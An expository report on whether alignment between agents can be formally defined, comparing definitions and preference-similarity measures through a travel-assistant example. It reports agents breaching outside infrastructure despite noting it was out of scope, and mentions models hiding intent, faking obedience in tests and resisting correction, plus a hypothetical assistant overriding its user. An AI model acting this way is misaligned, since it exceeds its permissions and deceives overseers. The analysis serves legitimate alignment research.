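# Whether alignment between two agents is a natural concept that can be formalised

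## The question and the concepts it needs

Alignment is a relation between two agents in which the aims or conduct of one fit those of the other. AI researchers mostly use the word for the fit between an AI system and the people it works for. Economists have long studied much the same relation, for instance between clients and brokers, under the name of the principal-agent problem. People who use the word "alignment" disagree about whether it has one exact definition, several, or none.

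A small example shows the difficulty. An assistant, who may be a person or a program, books Ana's travel to another city. Ana values going by train at 2, by flight at 1 and by car at 0. The assistant values these options at 2, 0 and 1. On most days the assistant books the train, which is Ana's favourite. When the train is full, it hires a car, which is the worst option for her. How far is the assistant aligned with Ana? If we compare only their favourite options, they are completely aligned. If we compare the options in pairs, they agree on two pairs out of three, since both prefer the train to the flight and the train to the car but they disagree on flight against car. And if the train is usually full, Ana might reasonably say that the assistant wants the opposite of what she wants.

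### Two ends and what holds between them

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) starts from the observation that the word "alignment" describes a binary relation, so a claim about alignment has to specify which thing x is to be aligned and which properties y it has to satisfy. Both are hard to specify. John Wentworth, in *What Is the Alignment Problem?*, similarly separates "alignment of what" from "alignment to what", and argues that a language model by itself is generally neither aligned nor unaligned. Once someone connects it to a user or to tools, we can ask how well the objective given to the model matches human values, and how well the model's effects match that objective.

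The principal is the person, group or system on whose behalf an agent acts. The target is what the agent should match about the principal. For Ana, the target could be the instruction she typed, what she meant by it, what she prefers, or what would be good for her. The rival verbal definitions differ mostly in which target they choose.

The relation itself also needs a definition. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. Its example of maximal alignment is an agent A whose only desire is to see B's desires satisfied. The example does not quite match the description, because overlap is symmetric and the example runs in one direction. If Ana comes to prefer flying, an assistant of this kind changes with her, but nothing requires Ana to follow the assistant. Two strangers who happen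 to like trains overlap perfectly, yet neither would follow the other's change of mind. The paper calls its account vague, and lists among the open questions what "overlap" precisely means and how many different agents would count as maximally aligned.

If alignment comes in degrees, a definition also needs a scale. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes a scale from −1 to 1, given by the correlation between the objectives of the affected agent and those of whoever is in control. Correlation measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together. With equal weight on all three trips, Ana and her assistant score 0.5. The score falls to −1 if the train is removed, and rises to 1 if the car is removed instead. Because the list of cases can change the score even when no one's preferences change, the paper makes the weighting of cases part of the definition. It also distinguishes alignment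 from authorization, since a benevolent controller may be highly aligned with people who never appointed it.

All of this concerns goals, but *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that the agent's actions are what ultimately matter to a principal. An assistant who shares Ana's values exactly can still put her in a car by misreading the timetable, while the assistant with the wrong values puts her on the train most days.

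### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an economic agent as an entity with preferences. Wentworth uses a broader definition, which includes any system that can be briefly described as choosing its outputs, given its inputs, to push its surroundings towards a consistent goal. A thermostat is an agent by this definition, and it is well aligned with the people in the room if they find its target temperature comfortable. In this report, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can usefully describe as choosing among options in pursuit of preferences. A falling stone is not an agent in this sense, because crediting it with a preference for the ground improves no prediction.

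A preference is a comparison: Ana prefers the train to the flight. A utility function puts a number on each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Ranks alone would do if every choice had a certain result. Most do not, and for those the standard theory weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, which gives the expected utility of the act:

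EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Suppose the train is full but has a waiting list, and that by the time Ana hears about a seat the last flight will have sold out, so that she will have to drive if no seat turns up. With a 60% chance of a seat, the waiting list is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 to her, and she should join it rather than take the flight at 1. With a 40% chance it is worth 0.8, and she should fly. That is what it means to place the flight halfway between car and train: at even odds she has no preference. (The assistant, who ranks the flight last, would put her on the waiting list at any odds.)

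Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten and adding five gives 25 for the train, 15 for the flight and 5 for the car. The waiting list is then worth 17 at a 60% chance and 13 at a 40% chance, so she still chooses it over the flight in the first case and takes the flight in the second. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive one, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. Squaring her original numbers, however, gives 4, 1 and 0, which keeps the ranking but changes a choice: at a 40% chance the waiting list is now worth 1.6 and beats the flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Two sets of numbers rank the outcomes identically, but taking the umbrella is better under one and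 leaving it at home is better under the other. Besides the ranking, a utility function represents the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. In the ice-cream example of LessWrong's page *utility function*, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla, and adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one doesn't change that ratio.

Ana's 2 and the assistant's 2 are therefore not the same amount of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens comparing them to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. If doubling only the assistant's numbers changes a proposed alignment measure, that measure partly reflects the choice of units. Correlation stays the same under this doubling, but the plain distance between the two lists of numbers changes.

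### When the best choice depends on someone else's

Unlike trains and waiting lists, another agent may try to guess what Ana will do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fugitive has to cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far bank. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will expect it, so the fugitive should avoid it, and the pursuer can work that out too. Game theory studies situations of this kind. A strategy is a plan of what to do. The fugitive can escape the regress with a mixed strategy, which sets the probability of taking each bridge and leaves the choice between them to chance.

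A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. Suppose the trains are on strike and Ana's phone is dead, so the assistant can't reach her. She goes to either the airport or the car-hire desk, and the assistant books either a flight or a car. If their choices don't match, she stays at home, which both value at −1. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Assistant books flight | Assistant books car |
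|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the airport | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Ana goes to the car-hire desk | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other player is doing. If the assistant books the flight, Ana's best response is to go to the airport. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no one gains by changing alone. This table has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both choose the flight, or both choose the car. It has a third in mixed strategies, in which Ana goes to the airport with probability 2/3 and the assistant books the flight with probability 1/3. They miss each other with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of −1/3, which is worse for both than either of the other two equilibria.

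The definition of equilibrium doesn't require the outcome to be good, as the encyclopedia article *Nash equilibrium* notes. A bad outcome between two agents is therefore poor evidence that their preferences conflict, although people often infer conflict from it. Ana and the assistant both prefer any trip to none, but they can still end up with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army of brave soldiers who would all rather stand and fight, but who all run because each expects the others to.

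### Four questions

Disputes about whether alignment is a "natural" or "real" concept tend to conflate four questions: whether alignment has a precise definition, whether one definition is better justified than its rivals, whether a learning system would form the concept by itself, and whether anyone can check that two given agents are aligned. Answering yes to one question settles little about the others.

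Wentworth illustrates what a precise definition of alignment requires with a farmer who wants his new hen to be third in the flock's pecking order. The wish is easy to state exactly if the hens form an order, with no cycles in which one hen pecks a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Hens do roughly form such an order, but they might not have. Alignment has similar preconditions. If Ana preferred train to flight, flight to car, and car to train, no utility function would represent her preferences, and "the assistant's utilities match hers" would have no meaning. Wentworth focuses mostly on what must be true of agents and human values for talk of alignment to make sense. He says much less about what it means for two given goals to be aligned, which is the question the mathematical proposals start from.

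Several precise definitions of alignment may be available, so whether one of them is best is a separate question. Jha and colleagues think a single unifying ideal is implausible because the ideals in use conflict. For example, work that stops a model from stating falsehoods helps people who worry about misinformation, but it may trouble those who worry about an AI takeover, since it also makes the model more competent. They conclude that if a measure advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can cover both. That doesn't seem to follow, since a drug can help the heart and harm the liver while health remains one concept. Their ideals also differ over what is being aligned and to what, so a defender of unity could reply that alignment is one relation that holds between different things. The harder test is whether rival definitions remain once everyone agrees on what is being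 aligned and to what. In Ana's case they do, because the same six numbers gave "completely", "two pairs out of three" and 0.5.

A precise definition also tells us little about what a learner would pick up. "Trips whose price in cents is a prime number" is exact, but nobody would form this concept from experience of travel, because it doesn't help predict anything else about a trip. Conversely, Wentworth observes that people had a sound working grasp of pecking orders for centuries before anyone measured them or proved anything about them. In this report, a natural concept is one that many different learners would form from the same world because it summarises what is useful for prediction. Whether alignment or human values qualify is at least partly an empirical question.

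The practical difficulty is checking whether an agent is aligned. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) treats value alignment in general as the principal-agent problem, which also arises between customer and grocer or homeowner and estate agent, and stresses that in every case one side knows things the other does not. It cites a result from the economists Laffont and Martimort that if the agent had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly, even if their objectives conflicted. Ana cannot see her assistant's values, and thirty train bookings in a row fit an assistant with values 2, 0 and 1 exactly as well as one who shares hers. An AI system's record may be even more misleading. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It,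 Everyone Dies*, warns that models trained to predict human text might play the part of an obedient system in many tests without having the disposition the tests are meant to detect.

### Hard to learn and hard to keep

"Unnatural" covers two complaints. One is that a concept is hard to learn, so a system trained on the world or on human writing would not acquire it, or would acquire something that resembles it only in familiar cases. The other is that a disposition is hard to keep, because the effective pursuit of a system's goals tends to erode it, even though the system may understand what is wanted. A dieter, for example, can know the rules of a diet exactly and still abandon it within days. A native accent, by contrast, is very hard for a foreigner to acquire but also hard for a native speaker to lose.

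The second complaint comes up most often about corrigibility, the disposition to accept and assist correction or shutdown by the principal without manipulating them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls corrigibility "anti-natural", arguing that it runs against the kind of thinking that makes a system good at solving problems in general. The same page argues that training for corrigibility is liable to produce brittle substitutes that look right only in training, and that researchers have found the property difficult even to characterise. A reader could accept any one of these three claims and reject the others.

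The two complaints also need different evidence. If the worry is that an assistant could not learn what "leave the decision to Ana" means, we can ask it to sort new cases, or look inside it for something that tracks the distinction. Good results would not address the other worry, because an assistant that predicts exactly when Ana would want to be asked might still book the car without asking her. To test whether the disposition lasts, we would have to observe how the assistant behaves as it becomes more capable and as asking Ana starts to interfere with something it is trying to achieve.

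## What alignment has been said to relate

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he gave this property the narrower name "intent alignment". Other definitions focus more on what the agent should match or on what it actually does, and the same assistant can be aligned under one definition but not under another.

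### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano's example of an aligned agent is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. They may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee one without realising that H would mind. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The assistant is still aligned, because Christiano uses the word to describe motives. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned.

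Christiano distinguishes two readings of "trying to do what H wants". Suppose A aims to do whatever H wants and goes to buy apples, thinking that H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants, whatever that is (the *de dicto* reading), but is not trying to do the particular thing H wants, which is to buy oranges (the *de re* reading). Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so he counts A as aligned. He thinks the *de re* reading is defensible but likes it less, because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and expects to need different techniques.

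The readings also differ when the principal changes her mind. An assistant that simply wants Ana to go by train will keep booking trains after she comes to prefer flying. An assistant that wants whatever Ana wants also has a reason to ask her what she prefers. Christiano expects an aligned AI, when deciding whether to ask, to weigh how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be, though it may misjudge this too.

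Christiano says that if an assistant can't even recognise or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. If it can, there seems to be no limit to how mistaken it can be about Ana and still count as trying to do what she wants. An assistant that strands Ana out of devotion, convinced that she secretly longs to be stranded, would be aligned with her. This uncomfortable conclusion follows directly from separating motives from knowledge.

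Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". He still expects the definition to correspond to a more precise concept that "cleaves reality at the joints", but says this may not become clear, one way or the other, until the field has made significant progress.

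### Six things an agent could match

Christiano left "what H wants" open. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) addresses that half of the problem and lists six possible targets for alignment, mostly for the case of one person and one agent. Each target after the first is meant to fix a fault in an earlier one.

Alignment with *instructions* means that "the agent does what I instruct it to do". The problem is that the agent may take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Alignment with *expressed intentions* means that "the agent does what I intend it to do". This requires the agent to understand language and custom well, and even perfect understanding wouldn't help if the intention were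 irrational, misinformed or harmful.

With *revealed preferences*, "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer". The agent can observe behaviour, but many different preferences can fit the same behaviour. Gabriel's deeper worry is that preferences may be the wrong guide for the agent. People want things that harm them, some want to restrict or hurt others, and those who have had little may have learned to want little. With *informed preferences*, the agent does what I would want if I knew the facts and reasoned well. But as Gabriel notes, following Hume, a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still want to harm themselves or someone else.

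If the target is *interest* or *well-being*, the agent does "what is best for me, objectively speaking". This rules out helping with self-harm, but stealing may be in a person's interest even though they aren't entitled to steal. If the target is *values*, the agent does "what it morally ought to do", as defined by an individual or society. Gabriel prefers values, partly because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, an agent could follow Ana's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. He doesn't think we need to settle whether objective values exist, because in practice an AI would be aligned with people's beliefs about value.

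Later work keeps the list but also considers whether alignment should involve more than one person. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and objects that research has tended to consider only a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user's preferences, goals and well-being should count.

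All six of Gabriel's formulas begin with "the agent does", whereas Christiano's begins with "is trying to". Gabriel presents his list as a choice of target, but moving from Christiano's definition to one of Gabriel's also changes the required relation between the agent and the target, from trying to doing.

### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between a thing x and the properties y that x should have. They sort the research literature into three ideals, whose definitions differ in both x and y.

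*Task reliability* is the ideal that an AI "does that which we want it to do". Here x is the AI's behaviour on measurable tasks and y is the developer's intentions. A system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. For *social judiciousness*, x is deployed AI systems together with their surroundings, and y is some external normative standard. A system is misaligned if its outputs "create, perpetuate, or exacerbate" undesirable trends in society. For *takeover avoidance*, x is the state of the world that a future, highly capable system optimises for, and y is any such state that doesn't involve taking over. A system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world".

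Progress on one ideal can be a setback for another. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers want while making its users addicted or polarised, so it achieves task reliability but not social judiciousness. Similarly, training a language model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable makes each output look better, but it may also teach the model to hide its intent, which is a setback for preventing a takeover.

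Part of the trouble, on their account, is that developers check for good and bad behaviour in different ways. Write D(a) for "the AI does a" and W(a) for "we want it to do a". "Whatever it does, we want" and "whatever we don't want, it doesn't do" are then the same condition:

D(a) → W(a) is equivalent to ¬W(a) → ¬D(a)

A developer can test whether a system does well on a fixed set of mathematics problems, but nobody can list everything the system should not do. Training may therefore raise both the mathematics score and the rate of invented facts. Jha and colleagues report that OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini invented more facts than GPT-4.5 did.

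Jha and colleagues conclude that the ideals are incompatible in the way that "red all over" and "green all over" are. Their examples support a weaker claim, that some of the *work* towards these ideals conflicts. A system could in principle be reliable, good for society and uninterested in power, and they accept that other work, such as filtering training data, can serve several of the ideals at once. The weaker claim is enough to support their practical advice that researchers should say which ideal they mean.

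Their definitions also use different verbs, a difference they leave out of their comparison of the two ends. A reliable system *does* what we want, an injudicious one *causes* or worsens a trend, and a dangerous one *optimises for* something.

### Four assistants

The following example shows how much these differences matter. Ana has a meeting in another city and writes to her assistant, "The usual, please," meaning a seat on the morning train. Unless stated otherwise, what Ana prefers is also good for her.

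The *devoted* assistant aims only to do whatever Ana wants. It relies on a travel profile from her previous job, when she usually flew, and books a flight.

The *paid* assistant books the train. It earns a fee for every trip a client is happy with, and it would book her a hire car instead if the car-hire firm paid more.

The *saboteur* wants Ana to miss her meeting, so it books her on a flight that it expects a strike to cancel. The unions settle overnight and the flight leaves on time. The train she wanted to take gets stuck in a tunnel for six hours.

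The *guardian* knows that Ana has a fever. Ana knows this too, and her doctor has rightly advised her to stay in bed, but she still wants to travel. The assistant books nothing because rest is better for her.

The table shows whether each assistant is aligned with Ana. For the three ideals, she stands in for the developer. For social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, only misalignment is defined, so an assistant that isn't misaligned counts as aligned.

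| Definition | Devoted | Paid | Saboteur | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to do whatever she wants | Yes | Yes, if trying for pay counts | No | No |
| Tries to do the particular thing she wants | No | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expressed intentions | No | Yes | No, unless "to get there" was the intention | No |
| Revealed preferences | No | Yes | No | No |
| Informed preferences | No | Yes | Only in hindsight | No |
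| Interests | No | Yes | Only in hindsight | Yes |
| Values | Depends on the moral code | Yes | Depends on the moral code | Depends on the moral code |
| Task reliability | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social judiciousness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover avoidance | Yes | Yes, if earning fees is harmless | No | Depends on whether overriding her is undesirable |

The paid assistant does best, but it would fail the standard in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The paper's example of maximal alignment, applied to Ana, is an agent whose *only* desire is to see her desires satisfied. Christiano's wording doesn't settle whether the paid assistant is aligned, because an agent can be trying to do what you want and also be doing it for the money, as a taxi driver is.

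In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that in economics, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If both sides have the same information, a contract can get a selfish agent to do what the principal wants. If they don't, an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still do something the principal doesn't want. LaCroix thinks AI is different because people have to supply the system's objective and can't specify it completely, so mismatched objectives alone can cause the problem.

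Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective, for example by concluding that an AI trained by rewards must be a paid assistant. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but few people go about their day trying to maximise their number of descendants.

The guardian counts as aligned under definitions whose target is what is good for Ana, but not under those whose target is what she said, meant or wants. Giving her more information would not change what she wants, since she already has all the relevant facts and still wants to go. Whether the guardian does what it morally ought to do depends on how much paternalism Ana's moral code, or her society's, allows.

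People who agree on the target can still disagree about whether the devoted assistant is aligned. Suppose everyone agrees that only what Ana wants this morning matters, and that she wants the train. The assistant is aligned if alignment means trying to do whatever she wants, but not if it requires succeeding.

In the saboteur case, a fully informed Ana would have chosen the flight if "informed" includes knowing about the tunnel, but the train if it covers only what anyone could have known the evening before. Gabriel's formula allows either reading.

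### Judging in hindsight

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses this question of timing to argue that alignment is not well defined. He says defenders of the concept must either infer misalignment from what eventually happens or treat alignment as a property that a system has relative to a specified target, and he thinks both options fail.

Großmann argues against inferring misalignment from outcomes, first because nobody can observe an intention directly. The word "intention" may also refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If we choose among these after something has gone wrong, we can call almost any harm "unintended". "Misalignment" then means failure in general, and no observation could show that a system was aligned. Großmann adds that an aligned system may cause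 harm by accident and a misaligned one may fail to cause any. The devoted assistant is an example of the first, and the saboteur is an example of the second.

Großmann illustrates the problem with an AI system that, in the year 2000, invents the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The invention might reasonably count as aligned, given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, someone who judges only by eventual consequences would have to say that the system was misaligned in 2000, though nothing about the system or its makers' intentions in that year had changed. The verdict could change again, since nobody has said how long we should wait before judging. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, in which courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time. He argues that people should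 likewise fix the intentions or other targets of alignment beforehand, and not reconstruct them from the consequences.

The example is convincing, but only against some of the definitions. Under Christiano's definition, the inventing system was aligned in 2000 if it was trying to do what its operators wanted, and later harm can't change that. The example counts against defining alignment as social judiciousness, or as serving someone's interests if those are measured by outcomes.

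Großmann himself cites a case in which misalignment could be recognised without hindsight. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of them wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but carried on because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the attack as a misalignment incident. The agents had crossed a limit that at least one of them stated during the attack, so it would have been a misalignment incident even if it had done no damage.

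Only the rule that picks out the target has to be fixed beforehand. "Whatever Ana asks for on the day" is a definite rule, even though nobody knows yet what she will ask for. If Ana instead had to write down today everything she will want next month, an assistant that followed the list would be aligned with Ana as she is today.

Großmann's objection to the other option, alignment relative to a specified target, is that human values don't supply a unique target. People disagree, it is hard to find out what they want, and what they want changes, sometimes because of the AI itself. Even narrow cases involve contested choices. Researchers who removed gender bias from a language system's associations deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which link was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.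 Großmann accepts that people might choose principles for AI by a fair process, as Gabriel and others propose, but replies that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. He concludes that alignment is "fundamentally underspecified".

### "Taller than" and "bigger than"

A term can be underspecified and still be well defined. "Taller than" is a precise relation, even though it can compare any two people and speakers may disagree about which two to compare. If someone says only "Ana is taller", we ask "than whom?" rather than conclude that height is a confused idea. By the same reasoning, the long list of possible targets shows that alignment has a free parameter, which each speaker has to specify. Großmann partly concedes this when he says that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle.

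*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability", which is making AI systems do what their creator or user intends, whether that is good or bad, from "goalcraft", which is choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Arguments about whose values should count, and which values, belong to goalcraft, so leaving them unsettled doesn't make aimability any less definite.

Leaving a free parameter unspecified still causes trouble. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, observe that "alignment" suggests moral harmony between AI and human values in public debate, but usually means something much narrower in technical work, such as learning from people's stated preferences. A company can benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. There may also be more than one parameter to specify. According to LaCroix,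 to ask whether a system is aligned we need to know for whom, to what degree and by what standard. This gives "aligned" more terms than "taller than", which makes it more complicated but no less precise.

The comparison with "taller than" fails at a different point. One person can be taller than another in only one way, but an assistant can be aligned with a given target by trying to meet it, by meeting it, or by bringing about the result the target was for. The devoted assistant tries and fails, and the saboteur gets Ana to her meeting without trying to. "Bigger than" is a closer comparison. One person can be taller and another heavier, so "bigger" has several exact senses, and the question of which person is really bigger has no definite answer until we choose one. The free-parameter reply therefore shows that disagreement about targets doesn't by itself rule out a precise definition of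 alignment. It doesn't show that there is only one definition, and it doesn't make "trying" precise.

Still, the senses of "aligned" may be more closely related than those of "bigger". A single trip exaggerates the difference between trying to help and helping. Over many different mornings, the saboteur would do badly, because strikes seldom end overnight. The devoted assistant would do well whenever its information was right, and would change the booking as soon as Ana explained. The paid assistant would do well until the car-hire firm made its offer. If we judge the assistants by their conduct over enough mornings, we begin to reach the verdicts that we wanted from judging their motives.

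The drawback is that this adds another parameter, the range of mornings, and Großmann's demand applies to it even more strongly than to the target. Someone who chose the range afterwards could make even the saboteur look aligned by counting only the mornings when it books the train because it wrongly expects the line to be blocked.

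## Alignment as similarity of preferences

If we define alignment by preferences rather than conduct, it is the similarity between two agents' utility functions. A measure of alignment then has to compare Ana's utilities for train, flight and car (2, 1 and 0) with her assistant's (2, 0 and 1) and produce a single number.

The simplest method is to count preferences. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring their Alignment* (2025), which deals with language models that choose on a user's behalf, proposes measuring alignment as the share of the user's strict preferences that the chooser does not violate. Ana's assistant again scores two out of three. Counting avoids the problem of units, but it would give a perfect score to an assistant whose values are the squares of Ana's, even though the two would sometimes choose differently under uncertainty. To detect that difference,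 a measure has to use the numerical values without depending on their units.

### Baseline, size and distance

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, propose a measure that does this. They study situations in which several principals each hand their choices to an agent of their own, and the agents then interact. For one principal and one agent, they first subtract a baseline c from each utility function, then divide what remains by its size m:

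u_ν = (u − c(u)) / m(u − c(u))

The baseline has to move with the numbers, so that doubling them and adding five doubles the baseline and adds five to it. The mean does this. Writing û for the principal's utility function and u for the agent's, they then apply the same m to the difference between the two results, and define alignment as

1 − ½ · m(û_ν − u_ν)

For Ana and the assistant, we can use the mean as the baseline and the root mean square as the size (square the numbers, average them, take the square root). Both means are 1, and subtracting them leaves 1, 0 and −1 for Ana and 1, −1 and 0 for the assistant. Both lists now have size √(2/3), or about 0.82. Dividing by it gives roughly 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for Ana and 1.22, −1.22 and 0 for the assistant. These differ by 0, 1.22 and −1.22, which has a root mean square of 1, so the alignment is 1 − ½ = 0.50. Subtracting the baseline and dividing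 by the size also undoes any change of units. We halve the difference because two lists of size 1 can be at most 2 apart, so exact opposites score 0.

With this choice of baseline and size, the score depends only on the correlation ρ between the two utility functions:

alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

Ana and her assistant have a correlation of 0.5 and a score of 0.50, but this is a coincidence, since preferences with a correlation of 0 score about 0.29. An assistant that is indifferent between all three trips leaves a list of size zero, which cannot be divided by its size. *The Axiom of Consent* excludes such agents from its correlation measure and says they need a distance-based alternative. Sourbut and colleagues replace the indifferent agent's list with zeros, which puts it at distance 1 from Ana and gives it 0.50, the same score as her real assistant. An assistant with the same preferences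 as Ana, but extremely weak ones, scores 1, because dividing by size removes the strength of a preference along with its units.

### What the measure has to satisfy

Sourbut and colleagues set five requirements for their measures, some of which concern groups as well as pairs:

1. Alignment and capability can occur in any combination, for single agents and for groups.
2. An agent and its principal are perfectly aligned exactly when their preferences are identical, and perfectly misaligned exactly when they are opposite. A group is perfectly aligned exactly when all its members have identical preferences.
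3. Maximally capable agents achieve the highest total welfare available to them. If each is also perfectly aligned with its principal, the principals achieve theirs.
4. In a perfectly aligned group, the best joint outcome is as good as if every member got a personal favourite.
5. Rewriting the numbers without changing the preferences they represent leaves the scores alone.

The second requirement excludes some natural ways of measuring size. If we used the largest entry instead of the root mean square, Ana's exact opposite, with normalised values of −1, 0 and 1, would be at the maximum distance of 2 from her. But so would an assistant with values of −1, −1 and 1, which loves the car and dislikes the other two trips equally, even though it doesn't reverse her preference for train over flight. The root mean square puts only the exact opposite at the maximum distance.

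The first requirement matters most for the choice of weights. Sourbut and colleagues reject weighting each outcome by how often it occurs, because what occurs depends partly on skill. The case for such weights is that they ignore disagreements about outcomes that will never come about if everyone plays sensibly. But suppose Ana's assistant learns to get returned tickets for full trains. It now books the train more often, so a score weighted by frequency would go up, although the assistant's preferences haven't changed. Such a score would also make it harder for Ana to tell whether a bad week was due to the assistant's lack of skill or its aims. Training or better tools could help a clumsy assistant, but more skill would make an assistant with the wrong aims worse for her. Measures that depend on the strategies played are better seen as measures of how one player's conduct affects another's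 payoff.

### Three weightings

The calculation above weighted the three trips equally. We could instead use a weighted mean and a weighted root mean square to give more weight to outcomes that matter more or seem more plausible. The requirements allow any positive weights.

Suppose we keep everyone's preferences the same but put a weight of 0.8 on the train and 0.1 on each of the others. Both means become 1.7, the correlation rises to 0.76, and the alignment rises to about 0.65. If we instead put 0.1 on the train and 0.45 on each of the others, both means are 0.65, the correlation is −0.05, and the alignment falls to about 0.27.

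The weights can also change which of two assistants is better aligned. A rival assistant might value the train at 1, the flight at 2 and the car at 0. It would agree with Ana that the car is worst but would book a flight when she wants the train.

| Weights on train, flight, car | Ana's assistant | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 1/3 each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

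Someone who can choose the weights could give Ana and her assistant any score strictly between 0 and 1, because putting almost no weight on a trip has nearly the same effect as removing it. The same is true of any two agents who agree about one pair of outcomes and disagree about another.

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how we list the outcomes. If we list a window seat and an aisle seat on the train separately, and neither Ana nor the assistant cares which she gets, the train counts twice and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Sourbut and colleagues consider restricting the weights to outcomes that a given theory of play predicts, but note that "the weighting is still underdetermined". The score is exact once we state the weights, but without them we can't put a number on how similar two agents' preferences are, unless those preferences are identical or opposite.

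### Tying distance to loss

Our best hope of singling out one measure is to ask what we want it for. If Ana wants to know how much she could lose by letting the assistant choose, many measures are already ruled out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect a numerical reward for each step it takes, have studied the closely related question of how far a learned reward function is from the one its designers intended. They usually tested this by training a system on the learned reward and seeing what it did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this test can miss a bad reward function. If a user prefers A to B to C and the system has learned to prefer A to C to B, it will go to A and look fine until A becomes unreachable, and then it will go to C. Ana's assistant is in the same position, with the train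 as A.

Their alternative, EPIC, compares the reward functions directly. It first removes differences that can't affect which course of action is best. Suppose a navigation system gets a point for every station that brings Ana nearer to her destination and loses one for every station that takes her further away. All routes that get her there earn the same total from these points, so the points don't affect the choice of route. The general form of this adjustment, called potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any rating of states and γ is the discount on later rewards. EPIC converts each reward function to a standard version without the shaping. The distance between the two reward functions is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their standard versions over a chosen distribution of possible steps, the "coverage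 distribution". In a one-off choice such as Ana's, with no shaping to remove, this distance is exactly 1 minus the alignment score we calculated above.

What EPIC adds is a guarantee. The regret of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system follows the best policy for reward B when reward A is what matters, then

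regret ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of reward A, and K is large if either reward's best policy often takes steps that the coverage distribution gives little weight. We still have to choose the weights, but we now have a reason to spread them over everything that might plausibly happen. Gleave and colleagues found in their experiments that EPIC gave similar results across a range of coverage distributions. Ana's case, with only three outcomes, may be unusually sensitive to the choice of weights. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a wide spread tests a learned reward function on steps unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

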